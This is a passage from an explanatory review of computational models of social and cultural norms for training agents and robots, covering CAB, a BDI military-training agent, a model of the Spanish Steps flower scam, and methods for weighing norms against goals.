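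Their best example involves a fictitiously named people, the Shiri-Stawks, who dislike elites. If the visitor gives a Shiri-Stawk official an expensive bottle of French wine, the gift has positive effects on four states:

- The official sees himself as an elitist.
- He believes that the visitor sees him as an elitist.
- He sees the visitor as an elitist.
- He feels a little more familiar with the visitor.

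These links all have plus signs, yet the gift is a mistake. Being an elitist, or being taken for one, has a negative utility for him, so a positive effect on either state lowers the total. With an illustrative effect of +0.5 and a utility of −40, the result is −20. The sign of a CAB link is therefore not enough to determine whether the action was polite. A designer can avoid the confusion by phrasing every state as something people want ("agent is not an elitist"), so that plus always means upholding a norm and minus always means breaking one. The Farid and Fritz table follows this convention.

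The alcohol link would also work better with a state about the other person's view. An offer of whisky doesn't make Farid a worse Muslim, but it may well make him think the visitor assumes he drinks. Linking the offer to that state would capture the insult, and Farid could refuse the bottle without becoming less observant.

### How discomfort turns into a refusal

In a training game, the captain's discomfort must have consequences. Solomon and colleagues add up the contributions of all the cultural states and call the total the character's socio-cultural satisfaction. This satisfaction affects the captain's confidence in the visitor's promises, which in turn affects his willingness to cooperate.

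The captain's default plan at the start of the meeting is to carry on with his normal police duties. He switches to helping with the market only if the utility of helping becomes greater. That utility depends partly on what the visitor has promised to do later, and the captain discounts each promise by an intention probability, which is his confidence that the visitor will keep it. CAB bases this confidence on satisfaction, whereas Virtual Humans, the earlier system it extends, based it on trust. If the visitor offends the captain, the captain's satisfaction falls, the promised aid seems less likely to arrive, and the plan that relies on it loses value.

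In an example from Bulitko and colleagues, a captain has a belief of 0.7 that he is familiar with the visitor, worth 150, and a belief of 0.2 that modesty has been respected, worth 250. Multiplying each value by its belief gives 105 + 50 = 155. This total lies 16% of the way up a scale from −150 to 1,710, so they use 16% as the intention probability. That reduces the effect of financial aid on the community from +0.6 to about +0.1. An offended captain therefore discounts the aid, while the −0.5 for the immodest shorts stays at full strength.

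The captain then agrees if helping the visitor has a higher total score than his normal duties. In another of their examples, normal duties score 0.8 × 300 = 240. Helping the visitor, which involves both the aid and the shorts, scores 0.7 × 300 = 210 for the community plus 0.2 × 250 = 50 for modesty. The total is 260, so he agrees. If his doubts about the visitor lowered the 0.7 to 0.6, helping would score 230 and he would refuse.

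This comparison contains a mistake. Helping wins only because it gets 50 points for modesty, even though it is the plan with the immodest uniforms. Normal duties has no modesty state, so it gets no credit for leaving everyone in long trousers. If it had one, and the captain's belief in his own modesty without the shorts were 0.7, normal duties would score 240 + 175 = 415 and he would refuse at once. The example comes from slides that explain the method, so the real program may have avoided the problem. Anyone who builds on the method has to score all plans on the same norms, or an agent will earn points for breaking a norm that its other plans are not scored on.

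If satisfaction replaces trust, a visitor who observes every courtesy but never delivers the money keeps the captain's confidence, while a blunt visitor who always delivers loses it. This exaggeration may be useful in a game that teaches manners, since it penalises rudeness. It is doubtful as a model of negotiators, because people can find someone charming and still not believe their promises.

Bulitko and colleagues also combine CAB with a model of emotions in which an uncertain good outcome produces hope and an uncertain bad one produces fear. When the visitor demands that the police clear the market, the captain feels threatened. Helping then gives him 210 hope and 20 fear, a net of 190, while his normal duties give him 240 hope. They propose applying the same method to cultural states. Farid would then fear in advance that he might appear unobservant, and a program could use that fear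 to make him steer the conversation away from drinks.

### Exchanging one culture for another

The CAB team wanted to be able to change a character's culture without rewriting the character. Van Lent and colleagues report that in ELECT BiLAT, their game for practising meetings and negotiations, Iraqi culture was spread throughout the program, so moving the game to another country would have meant rewriting much of it.

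The CAB prototype first loads a file containing the police captain's job, then one containing the culture, and then one containing the individual character's lines of dialogue. The captain is Farid with an Iraqi Sunni culture file and Fritz with a German one. The job stays the same, but Fritz needs his own lines and, in a graphical version, a different face, voice and set of gestures.

The two ways to make the exchange are not equally powerful. Van Lent and colleagues give every character the complete set of norms and change only the weights. A norm that a culture lacks has a weight of zero, as observance of Islam does for Fritz. Solomon and colleagues replace the whole network of actions, effects and states.

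Changing only the weights works when two cultures disagree about how much a norm matters, but not when they agree about the norm and disagree about which actions uphold it. Suppose that respect for one's host has a weight of 0.8 in both Osaka and Karlsruhe, and that a bow has an effect of +0.9 on respect. The bow then scores +0.72, and a robot that chooses the highest score will bow to hosts in both cities. The designer can avoid this by splitting the norm into "greets by bowing" and "greets by shaking hands" and switching one of them off in each city. But the list of norms then grows with every local gesture, and the program no longer records that the two greetings express the same respect. Replacing the links as well avoids these problems, because the German file can set the bow's effect to +0.2 and the handshake's to +0.9 while respect keeps its weight.

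Culture and job also overlap more than their separation into files implies. Van Lent and colleagues treat the norm against corruption as cultural, but it could go in the file for the captain's job, since a police officer in any country has a professional duty to refuse bribes. If a designer moved it there, Farid and Fritz would have the same weight for it and would no longer differ in the bribery row.

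Swapping seems to save work. Sagae, Ho and Hobbs (2012) built several social simulations with CultureCom, a later training system also designed for reuse, and built them again with finite state automata, which list every stage of an encounter and every possible move between stages. The first simulation took about as long to write with either method. For each later one, authors using CultureCom could reuse more of their existing material and needed less time. CultureCom came from Alelo, which sells language and culture training, so the developers were testing their own product.

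### What trainees learned from the links

In 2009, Solomon and colleagues tested whether people could learn a culture's norms from characters built this way. The participants were 37 employees of the institute that had created CAB, of whom 17 used the program and 20 worked only on paper.

All of them had to prepare for a negotiation with the Shiri-Stawks. The name was invented, but the culture model followed the Scots-Irish culture of Appalachia as described in a book by James Webb. The model had 36 actions, 35 states and 68 effects, and it included a dislike of elites, respect for the military and for gun rights, competitiveness and a strong sense of personal honour. The researchers changed the name so that nobody could rely on what they already knew or believed about the real group. They also used only text, so that clothes and accents would not influence anyone.

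The experiment had three parts:

1. In the training session, the users went through every available action with Shel, a police captain, and read his responses. The controls read the same list and wrote down, from common sense, why each action might be a good or a bad idea.
2. In the negotiation, the users chose actions for a meeting with Shir, a doctor with the same culture model as Shel but a different job. The controls chose actions on paper and got no response.
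3. In the final survey, everybody rated every cultural action from 1 (bad) to 5 (good) from the Shiri-Stawk point of view.

"Good" and "bad" in the results mean good and bad according to the culture model:

| Mean rating | Users of CAB | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions they had chosen | 4.70 | 4.09 |
| Good actions they had not chosen | 3.52 | 2.94 |
| Bad actions they had not chosen | 2.11 | 2.73 |

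The important comparison is between the last two rows. Among actions not chosen in the negotiation, the users rated the good ones 1.41 points above the bad ones. For the controls, the gap was 0.20, which was not statistically significant (p = .08). The users had evidently learned which actions the Shiri-Stawks liked, including actions they never tried on the doctor.

The researchers concentrated on unchosen actions because participants chose bad ones too rarely to analyse. This suggests that even people with no training avoided most blunders in the meeting. The game's benefit appeared in the survey, where participants had to judge every action and could not stay with the safe ones.

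The test was also fairly easy. The users had seen Shel respond to every cultural action during training, and the survey included no new actions, so they mostly had to remember his responses and assume that other Shiri-Stawks would agree. The controls got no information about the culture, so the experiment compares feedback from CAB with no feedback. A one-page list of Shiri-Stawk likes and dislikes might have worked just as well, and Solomon and colleagues said that they were already comparing CAB with other kinds of training.

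The experiment shows that people learned the links in the file, but not that those links are true of anyone in Appalachia. If a programmer had accidentally reversed every sign, Shel would have praised the French wine and scowled at the family's military history, and users would presumably have learned the reversed links just as well.

The team knew it needed better sources than the non-experts who had supplied data for its German culture model and perhaps its Iraqi one. Solomon, van Lent and colleagues (2008), in *A Language for Modeling Cultural Norms, Biases and Stereotypes*, planned for anthropologists to encode their own field data and build a library of culture models. By 2009 the team was working with experts on mainland Chinese and Japanese culture, partly to discover what the triples could not express. It already suspected that they could not express the order of actions. Each triple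 scores a single action, so triples can record that small talk and talking business are both good, but not that the small talk has to come first.

Even with expert help, somebody would have to check the finished files. Van Lent and colleagues proposed to evaluate the characters' believability, the software's reliability, how easily authors can add a culture, and whether the system can explain its behaviour. They put cultural appropriateness under believability and planned to measure it by having users try the system. But Iraqi police officers would be better judges of it than an American soldier who has never been to Iraq, who can find an inaccurate Farid believable.

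### The same links in a BDI agent

In CAB, the links mainly determine how a character interprets the player's behaviour. An agent that must behave well itself also has to apply the links to its own options. Van den Bosch, Kerbusch and Schram, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, did this in *Modeling Cultural Behavior for Military Virtual Training* (2012) by putting CAB's links into a BDI agent.

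The work was meant to help the Dutch army train soldiers to interact with people from the place they are going to. Such people are rarely available for training, and staff members who play them often fail to behave like them. In a prototype for this kind of training, the trainee enters a real room furnished as a local house, with virtual people projected on the walls. Sensors track the trainee so that the virtual people can look at him, and he can offend them by standing in the wrong place or staring at his host's wife.

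To fit CAB into a BDI agent, van den Bosch and colleagues treated CAB's actions as events and its states as beliefs. Whenever the agent perceives an event, it adopts the goal of judging the event against its cultural norms, carries out a plan to do so and stores the result. The stored results show which norms the trainee has respected or violated so far, and the agent's satisfaction score summarises them.

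The agent's own choices needed a different rule from CAB's. An intention probability can be 16%, but a BDI agent either intends to do something or doesn't. The TNO agent therefore works out how each available plan would change its satisfaction and selects the one with the largest increase or, if every plan would lower the score, the smallest decrease. Suppose that a host has to respond to the bottle of whisky, with these illustrative changes:

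| Plan | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Accept it and pour two glasses | −0.9 |
| Refuse it angrily | −0.4 |
| Refuse it politely and offer tea | +0.1 |

The host refuses politely. He prefers this even if there is no tea and the polite refusal alone comes to −0.1, much as a Nu-BDI agent picks its least bad plan.

The agent also considers some plans only at certain levels of satisfaction. It won't invite the trainee to dinner when the satisfaction score is low, and it will criticise him only then. Other thresholds turn the score into one of four moods (happy, neutral, angry or furious), which the trainee can see and learn from. A furious agent wants to end the conversation.

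Van den Bosch and colleagues gave each agent a personality as well as a culture, because soldiers would learn a stereotype if every Afghan villager in a game responded identically to a breach of etiquette. They used a standard psychological model of personality with five dimensions. Openness, agreeableness and neuroticism change how strongly a norm affects the agent, while extraversion and neuroticism change its mood. Conscientiousness has no effect, although one might expect conscientious people to care most about rules. Two agents with the same culture file can therefore react differently to the same handshake. Designers can also combine several sets of norms with different weights to create one agent who is very religious and another who is hardly religious.

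To test the program, the team presented a Western agent and an Arab agent each with ten events that complied with or broke its culture's norms. Satisfaction rose after respectful events and fell after violations, the moods fitted the events, the agents chose plans that conformed to their norms, and different personalities reacted differently. These results are good evidence that the software works but hardly any evidence about Arabs or Westerners, because the program computes the satisfaction score from the links, so a violation will lower it unless the code has a bug.

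Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to choose norms and weights that looked plausible, but they don't claim that their definitions are valid descriptions of the cultures. They say that soldiers will need feedback that is valid for the specific culture. They add that the agent can deal with only one person at a time and that only field experiments can show whether the training works.

The separate files let people other than the programmers change the numbers. The project's military contractors adjusted the characters to match their own experience with local people in Afghanistan. Their knowledge was first-hand, but they had mostly seen how Afghans behave towards foreigners attached to an army. Four years earlier, Bulitko and colleagues had already listed CAB's many parameters, asked where they were supposed to come from, and suggested that a program might learn them from historical data.

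## What if an action's meaning depends on the setting and the observers?

A care robot notices soup on a resident's shirt and tells him. If they are alone, the remark is considerate, because he can change before anyone else sees it. If the robot makes the same remark across a full dining room, it humiliates him. An action-norm link with one fixed number must be wrong in at least one of these settings. Suppose the right effect on the resident's dignity is +0.4 in private and −0.6 in public. A designer who enters the average, −0.1, gets a robot that keeps quiet even in private, when he would have been grateful to be told.

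The effect of a public action also depends on how the audience reacts, so splitting the action into "tell privately" and "tell publicly" would not be enough. Mann, Feddes and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Humiliation More Intense?*, asked 115 people to respond to a scenario with a public insult. Participants reported more intense humiliation when the audience laughed, but an offer of support from an audience member made no difference. Every version had an insult and an audience, so a link for "insult in public" would still have needed two values, depending on whether the audience laughed.

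Ordinary acts have the same problem. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* lists 15 acts that researchers took from students' diaries, including talking, kissing, arguing and shouting. It defines everyday behaviour partly as something people could do almost anywhere. A single sign for "shout" would therefore have to apply both at a football stadium and at a funeral.

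### What an agent has to store about a norm

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) start from how people think about norms and work out what an agent would need to represent. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, and include much the same two conditions as Bicchieri does. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* makes the context optional, which suits norms that hold nearly everywhere, such as not hitting people.

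A preliminary study by Malle and colleagues provides some evidence for including the context every time. They asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. The method probably raised this figure. People asked about a jogging path will mention keeping to one side but are unlikely to mention telling the truth, even though that norm applies to joggers too.

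Norms also differ in strength. English phrases for this range from "it is suggested" to "it is required" and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden", and people largely agree on their order. Malle and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no operator of deontic logic with a number for each pair of action and context, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Mentioning the soup might get 0.8 when the robot is alone with the resident and 0.1 in the dining room. When every available action breaks some norm, the agent should keep its total violation as low as possible, giving more weight to stronger norms.

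People don't always do what they demand of each other, as with the thank-you notes, so the agent needs a separate estimate of how many people follow a norm. Malle and colleagues cite a proposal to represent this prevalence as a confidence interval around the strength. If half a community requires an act and the other half forbids it, the average is 0.5, and an agent without the interval will treat the act as one nobody minds either way.

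The agent also has to find the right norms quickly, since checking each possible action against every norm it knows could take too long. Malle and colleagues suggest organising norms as a network, with the strongest or most widely shared norms for a scene at the centre. The agent could collect clues (the room, the time of day, who is present and in what role) until it is fairly sure which context it is in, and then activate that context's norms. Alternatively, single features could activate norms directly. The care robot would then lower its voice whenever other people were within earshot, without first having to decide whether the gathering is a dinner or a party.

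### Whose opinion, and of whom?

A designer who gives an action a number for each context must still write down every context. In *Towards a computational model of social norms*, Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) instead calculate an action's effect from how the person performs it and what the observers believe.

The quantity that changes is a *culture-sanctioned social metric*, a number representing how far someone upholds a value such as politeness, dignity or generosity in an interaction. A culture sanctions a metric if it has a name for the metric, an informal way of evaluating it and rules of conduct that depend on it, and expects members to keep evaluating it for themselves and those around them. Money and time are also metrics, but people can measure them in euros and seconds.

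Each metric has five parameters, which the model writes as CSSM(culture, metric, subject, perspective, estimator). The subject is the person whose politeness or dignity is in question. The perspective is the person through whose eyes the model looks at the subject, and the estimator is the person who guesses what that view is. For John and Mary this gives:

| Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CSSM(Western, dignity, John, John, John) | John's estimate of his own dignity |
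| CSSM(Western, politeness, John, Mary, John) | John's estimate of how polite Mary thinks he is |
| CSSM(Western, politeness, John, Mary, Mary) | Mary's actual opinion of John's politeness |

John can act only on his own estimate of Mary's opinion, so if he wrongly thinks she enjoyed his joke, he may tell another. CAB's triples can also refer to what one person thinks another thinks, but in CAB the designer has to write each of these views as a separate state.

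The culture parameter allows for misunderstandings between cultures. In an example from Bölöni and colleagues, a Hungarian businessman named János publicly admits to his Chinese partner, Chen, that he made a mistake in a purchase order. Chen thinks János must feel he is losing face, and can't understand why he would do this to himself. János doesn't feel this, because he never learned to evaluate face in the Chinese sense. Chen's estimate can still affect the meeting, because Chen may step in to save János's face without János noticing.

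The culture parameter is also necessary because the same word can stand for different metrics in different cultures. The rules for "dignity" differ even among English-speaking cultures, and those for its dictionary translations into Urdu, Hindi and Hungarian can differ further. A designer who translates a culture file word for word may therefore attach the wrong rules to a metric.

### The flower that looks like a gift

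Bölöni and colleagues tested the model on a scam at the Spanish Steps in Rome. A seller offers a tourist a bouquet, and the tourist declines. The seller then holds out a single flower, gesturing as if it is a gift. When the tourist takes it, the seller walks a short distance away, then comes back after a while and asks for money. If the tourist tries to return the flower, the seller refuses to take it. Some tourists pay even though they know he is cheating them.

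The four participants in the model are the seller, the client, the client's spouse and the crowd. Only the seller and the client act, using 16 types of action, such as offering, declining, waiting and trying to return the flower. Fourteen progress states record what each person can do next, and four of these end the encounter. The four metrics are the Western versions of wealth, time, dignity and politeness. The client considers his dignity as he, his spouse and the crowd each see it. The seller may not care about his own dignity, but he has to care how the crowd sees him.

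The effect of an action on these metrics depends on *concrete beliefs*. These are beliefs about yes-or-no questions that an all-knowing observer could answer without knowing anything about the culture. The questions that matter here are whether the flower is a gift and whether the client has agreed to a transaction. The client and the seller both know that they haven't agreed on a sale, but the client worries about what the crowd thinks.

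The model updates beliefs using the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which divides a mass of 1 among "true", "false" and "undecided". If a belief has 0.4 on true, 0.1 on false and 0.5 on undecided, the evidence supports it to degree 0.4, and it could be true to degree 0.9. The model uses the lower number. The undecided share is useful because a client who has seen little evidence for a gift has not necessarily seen any against it.

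Each action adds evidence of its own. Offering the flower puts 0.3 on "it is a gift" and leaves 0.7 undecided, and each second of waiting puts 0.05 on "gift" and leaves 0.95 undecided. With these weights, the client's belief develops as follows:

| Event | Gift | Not a gift | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The seller offers the flower | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 15 seconds pass | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |
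| The seller asks for money | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As long as the evidence doesn't conflict, the rule multiplies the undecided shares, which gives 0.7 × 0.95¹⁵ = 0.32. The request for money counts entirely towards "not a gift". This contradicts the 0.68 for "gift", so the rule discards the 0.68 and scales the remaining 0.32 up to 1.

A belief that has reached 1 can never change. If the seller relented and told the client to keep the flower as a present, the rule would have to divide by zero. In the model, such a concession is supposed to set the belief to 1, but it cannot do so after a request for money.

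Bölöni and colleagues also state that an agent's own actions never change its beliefs, because it learns nothing from a choice it makes freely. Yet in their case study, when the client takes the flower, its estimate of how strongly the crowd believes there is an agreement jumps from 0 to about 0.25. This jump makes sense because people often do things knowing that they will change what onlookers think, which is why the general rule doesn't make sense.

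### How much an offence counts

An *action impact function* calculates how an action changes a metric. For money it can be simple subtraction, but dignity and politeness don't behave like money. Many cultures advise people to ignore small slights, which the model calls a sensibility threshold. There is also a saturation threshold, beyond which a worse offence does no further damage. Bölöni and colleagues model both with a logistic curve:

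L = K / (1 + exp(−B(x − M)))

Here x is the size of the offence, K is the height at which the curve levels off, M is the point where it rises fastest, and B is how steeply it rises. With K = 1, M = 0.5 and B = 10, the values are:

| x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Raising the offence from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.10, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.38. The designer makes K negative so that the curve represents a loss of dignity.

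The complete function is a sum of products of such curves. Multiplying two curves makes the effect large only when both conditions hold, for example when the words are rude and the crowd thinks they are unjustified. Adding curves can produce several plateaus, such as one where all minor insults have about the same effect and a higher one where all major insults do.

In the flower case, the attempt to return the flower has two settings, loudness (x) and rudeness (y). On the loudness scale, 0.1 is a whisper, 0.5 an authoritative tone and 1 a shriek. On the rudeness scale, 0.1 is a hint, 0.6 a command, 0.8 a targeted insult such as an ethnic slur, and 1 a threat of violence. The third input is b, the client's estimate of how far the crowd believes that he agreed to buy. The loudness part is almost a straight line, so the change in the client's public politeness simplifies to:

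change = x · [0.8 − L(y, 0.8, 0, 15) − L(y, 1, 0.95, 15) · L(b, 1, 0.65, 8)]

The numbers after y and b are K, M and B. (One constant in the published formula appears to lack a minus sign, which this version restores.) In an authoritative tone, the formula gives:

| What the client says | Crowd's belief 0.25 | Crowd's belief 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| A command | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| An ethnic slur | 0.00 | −0.03 |
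| A threat of violence | −0.01 | −0.19 |

The same threat harms the client about fourteen times as much if the crowd thinks he is backing out of a deal. If the crowd thinks the seller is a crook, it will excuse the threat as self-defence. A fixed sign and number for "threaten the seller" could not represent this difference.

Bölöni and colleagues first described each effect in words and chose a curve of roughly the right shape. They then adjusted the curve's constants with a grid search, which tries many combinations of values, until the curve matched the description. They therefore fitted the function to their own account of Western manners, not to measurements of people's reactions.

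Some of the results are strange. A slur carries only a seventh of the penalty for a threat, and almost none if the crowd dislikes the seller. According to the description in words, a louder voice doesn't make polite speech more polite, but the formula multiplies politeness by loudness as well. A whispered hint therefore gains the client 0.015, and a shrieked one 0.146. The researchers checked the function with a graph that kept loudness at 0.5, where this mistake cannot show up.

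### Why one client paid and another didn't

The paper applies the model to two encounters that the researchers saw on 6 July 2012. In one, the seller gave a flower to a woman who was with a man, waited 15 seconds and asked the man for money. The man quietly suggested that the seller take the flower back. The seller refused, and the man paid. In the other, a woman on her own was about to leave, so the seller asked for money only one second after she took the flower. She made the same quiet suggestion, and he refused. She then firmly ordered him to take the flower back, and he did.

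In the model, the outcomes differ because the man waited before trying to return the flower. By then, his estimate of the crowd's belief in an agreement had risen from about 0.25 to about 0.68. Bölöni and colleagues ran a version in which he refuses to pay and becomes louder and ruder. His dignity and public politeness collapse, while the seller loses hardly anything. In the woman's case, the crowd had seen her hold the flower for only a moment. In a version where the seller keeps refusing, the seller's public dignity collapses and the woman suffers only moderate losses.

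The man paid €5 (the price the model assumes) to avoid a public quarrel he was going to lose. An agent that cared only about money would have kept the €5, and the scam would rarely work on an empty street. The man's decision depended on what he thought the people around him believed, though they didn't have to do anything and most of them probably never noticed the flower.

The formula leaves a gap in this explanation. The woman succeeded with a command in an authoritative tone, and the same command would have lowered the man's public politeness by only about 0.001, yet he paid without trying it. Perhaps he foresaw that the seller would refuse again, leaving him with only insults and threats as options, or a command would have lowered his dignity more than his politeness. The paper doesn't include the function for dignity, so readers can't check this.

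### What two flower sales can validate

Bölöni and colleagues argue that a model of norms is useful if it can explain and predict behaviour in a non-trivial case. The flower scam is such a case, and the explanation is plausible. It also wasn't invented to fit the two encounters in the later paper. Bölöni had already explained why patient sellers succeed and hurried ones fail in *The Spanish Steps flower scam* (2012), presented at a conference in June 2012, a month before those encounters.

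But two encounters are very little evidence for a model with so many adjustable parts. The politeness function alone has 24 constants in its published form. The rule "clients pay if the seller waits long enough" predicts both outcomes equally well with only one constant. The encounters also differed in more than the wait, since the man had a companion to impress and the woman was already leaving. Bölöni and colleagues don't report how many sales they watched or how they chose these two. They mention clients who threw the flower on the ground and walked away in anger, but treat them as people who don't follow the norms. Clients' behaviour can't test the model if everyone who pays counts as confirmation and everyone who storms off counts as an exception.

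Nobody asked the man why he paid. He may have thought €5 was a fair price for being left alone, or he may have feared the seller. A better test would fix the constants before recording a few dozen sales, then compare the model's predictions with those of the waiting-time rule. The researchers could also ask clients what they thought the crowd believed.

Another untested assumption is that people who share a culture evaluate a metric in the same way. *Quantitative Framework For Social Cultural Interactions* (Bhatia, 2016) examined this assumption with a survey in which people rated metrics such as compassion, dignity and sabr (an Islamic virtue close to patience). In some of the survey's scenes, a robot replaced one of the humans. Ratings like these could replace the researchers' common sense as the source of the curves, at least for the scenes in the survey.

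Even with perfect curves, the model alone would not establish that the man should pay. Bölöni kept the metrics separate because people cannot directly convert dignity into euros. The researchers looked at the falling curves and judged that the loss was worse than losing the money. An agent would have to make that judgment itself.

Bhatia, Khan and Bölöni (2014), in *The Education of a Crook*, gave the seller a way to decide what to do. Their program learned by trial and error how much weight to put on each metric, then added up the weighted values to estimate how promising a situation was. It trained on five kinds of simulated client (casual, busy, arrogant, smart and wealthy) and learned a strategy that got some of them to buy the flower. The researchers wrote the clients' behaviour themselves, so the result is not evidence that the strategy would work on real tourists. It does show that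 a program can use a model of politeness to exploit polite people as well as to treat them politely.

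## How does an agent weigh norms against its goals and each other?

An agent that knows how each action affects its goals and the relevant norms still needs a rule for combining them. The man at the Spanish Steps, for example, had to choose between €5 and his dignity. With a filter, the agent rules out every action that breaks a norm and picks the most useful of the rest. With a ranking, it picks the action that offends least and uses its goals only to break ties. With a weighted sum, it scores norms and goals on one scale and picks the action with the highest total.

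### One decision, three answers

Suppose a care robot is bringing a resident a painkiller, and two other residents are blocking the corridor, deep in a private conversation. The robot has four options, with illustrative scores:

| Action | Value for the goal | Offence | Goal minus offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push between them | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Interrupt with "excuse me" | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Go round through the lounge, in front of the television | 4 | 1 | 3 |
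| Wait beside them and overhear | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The filter removes all four actions, because each breaks some norm. A robot with no permitted action will probably stay where it is and overhear the conversation, which is a worse offence than interrupting. With the ranking, the robot goes past the television, while with the weighted sum it says "excuse me", as most nurses would.

If somebody switches off the television, the detour offends nobody, and the filter and the ranking both select it. The filter and the ranking differ only when every option breaks a norm. The weighted sum still scores "excuse me" higher, by 7 to 4. It would score the original detour higher only if the designer multiplied all the offences by more than 5, so a ranking works like a weighted sum with a very large weight on norms.

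That enormous weight is a problem in emergencies. Even if the resident is having a heart attack and the robot is carrying medicine that could save him, the ranking still sends the robot through the lounge. Kammler (2025), in *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations*, makes a similar objection with the example of a red light, which people normally obey but may drive through in an emergency. BOID agents can't make this exception because their order of priority is fixed. A related design, B-DOING, ranks norms by their benefit to society and obligations by the cost of punishment, then combines these rankings with the agent's desires by a majority vote or a fixed order. Kammler finds these methods too vague to determine which motive would take priority.

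### Six courtesies and a bottle

The weighted sum handles the heart attack well because arriving quickly becomes more valuable. But it also allows trade-offs that people would reject. The bottle of whisky lowered Farid's comfort by 0.885. Suppose the visitor also asks after his family, praises the tea and offers four other courtesies, and each of the six is worth +0.15. Together they add +0.90, so Farid ends the meeting at +0.015, slightly more comfortable than if the visitor had never come.

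An agent that only wanted to please Farid would still leave the whisky at home, because that scores 0.90 rather than 0.015. The problem arises when the agent can't have the courtesies without the offence. If it has to choose between a warm evening that includes a whisky toast and a brief formal meeting that scores 0, it picks the evening with the whisky. An agent with its own reasons for being rude could also make small talk beforehand to offset the rudeness.

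People do accept some trades of this kind. A guest who comes ten minutes late but brings flowers has probably made up for it, since the offence was small and the flowers went to the person who had to wait. Trading is less realistic if the harm is permanent or the offended person doesn't regard the norm as negotiable. For example, asking about Farid's children is unlikely to make up for offering him whisky.

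One remedy is to cap the total that courtesies can contribute. With a cap of +0.3, the evening with the toast scores −0.585. Another is to reject any option that scores below −0.5 on a single norm. The toast then fails because it scores −0.855 for religious observance, regardless of how much the courtesies add. Mercuur and colleagues describe a similar method, threshold comparison, in which an option is good enough if it satisfies every value to a minimum degree. They didn't use it because it can't choose between two options that both pass, but a designer can use limits to discard options and a weighted sum to choose among the rest.

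Limits make most sense for a few grave offences. If every norm has a strict limit, the agent is using a filter again and may get stuck in the corridor. Even with a few limits, it needs a fallback for when every option crosses one, such as choosing the least serious violation. The exact position of a limit is also hard to defend. With a limit of −0.5, an agent can accept an offence of −0.49 if the benefits outweigh it, but not one of −0.51, and nobody can measure offence that precisely.

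### Do people trade at a constant rate?

The ultimatum-game study by Mercuur and colleagues gives some evidence about how people trade one value against another. Its value-driven players care about wealth and fairness. As a proposer demands more of the 1,000, satisfaction with wealth rises steadily. Satisfaction with fairness is complete at an equal split of 500 and falls to zero at a demand of 1,000.

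The researchers considered a plain weighted sum of the two. Above 500, each extra unit of money raises satisfaction with wealth by 1/1,000 and lowers satisfaction with fairness by 2/1,000. These rates never change, so the proposer has no reason to stop partway. It demands exactly 500 if wealth matters less than twice as much as fairness, and all 1,000 if wealth matters more than that. Human demands are spread out around their average, so the researchers chose a different formula:

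u = −i<sub>w</sub> / (s<sub>w</sub> + c) − i<sub>f</sub> / (s<sub>f</sub> + c)

Here i is the importance of wealth or fairness, s is how far the outcome satisfies it, and c is a constant. Because s is in the denominator, a further loss hurts more when a value is already badly satisfied. With c = 0.5, the two formulas lead to these demands:

| Importance of wealth / fairness | Weighted sum | Division formula |
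|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 500 | 525 |
| 1.25 / 0.75 | 500 | 631 |
| 1.5 / 0.5 | 1,000 | 743 |

Under the division formula, a proposer who cares three times as much about wealth as about fairness still leaves the other player about a quarter of the money. A designer could treat norms the same way, so that small offences take little to offset and grave ones take a great deal. The evidence for doing so is indirect, since people may treat religious duties differently from money.

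### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

The study's norm-driven players ignore wealth and fairness and try to work out what others expect. A responder rejects any demand above the average of those it has seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest rejected demand and the highest accepted one, so if those were 700 and 560, it demands 630.

Mercuur and colleagues simulated groups of 16 proposers and 16 responders and compared them with 5,950 human demands and replies from five earlier experiments. To model people's first-round behaviour, they let the simulated players practise until their behaviour settled:

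| Players | Average demand | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, first round | 562 | 0.81 |
| Learning to maximise money | 551 | 0.60 |
| Driven by values | 561 | 0.82 |
| Driven by norms | 494 | 0.50 |

The norm-driven responders accept only half the demands because about half of all demands are above average. The value-driven players' results are very close to the two human averages, but the researchers had tuned the average and spread of the players' preference for wealth over fairness to produce this match, so it is weak evidence that people decide this way.

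Over ten rounds, the norm-driven proposers closely followed the slow rise in human demands, but the norm-driven responders rejected offers far too often. The mixed population came close to human behaviour when a minority of its members, such as 10 out of 32, were norm-driven. Even in that population, no player had to weigh a norm against a value, because each used only norms or only values.

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, put both into the same player:

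demand = w × (demand based on values) + (1 − w) × (demand based on norms)

If a player would demand 700 based on its values and 560 based on the norm, and the weight on its values (w) is 0.25, it demands 0.25 × 700 + 0.75 × 560 = 595. After tuning, the simulated players demanded 558 on average in the first round, close to the human figure. By round 10 they demanded 647 and humans 584, so demands rose more in the simulation than among people.

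The paper reports an average w of −0.6, although w must lie between 0 and 1. This figure was probably swapped with the 0.5 reported for the preference for wealth over fairness. If so, the average w was 0.5, which means the average player gave values and norms equal weight.

This formula averages two actions, which works for sums of money. But a robot can't perform the average of a bow and a handshake, so for most norms it would have to combine the scores of the actions instead.

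Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an observer could work out a player's weights from its behaviour. The observer often can't. For example, if values and norms both suggest 600, the player demands 600 whatever w is. When the observer had seen at most four rounds, an average of 69 combinations of weights explained the demands equally well. After ten rounds, the observer found a single combination in 57% of cases. Asking the player two hypothetical questions, such as what it would demand next if the other player had accepted an offer instead of rejecting it, raised this to 84%.

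The observer knew the players' exact formula, which nobody knows for real people. Watching a guest bow to a host therefore reveals little about how much the guest would give up to bow, which is the number a weighted sum requires.

### Needs, and ways round a norm

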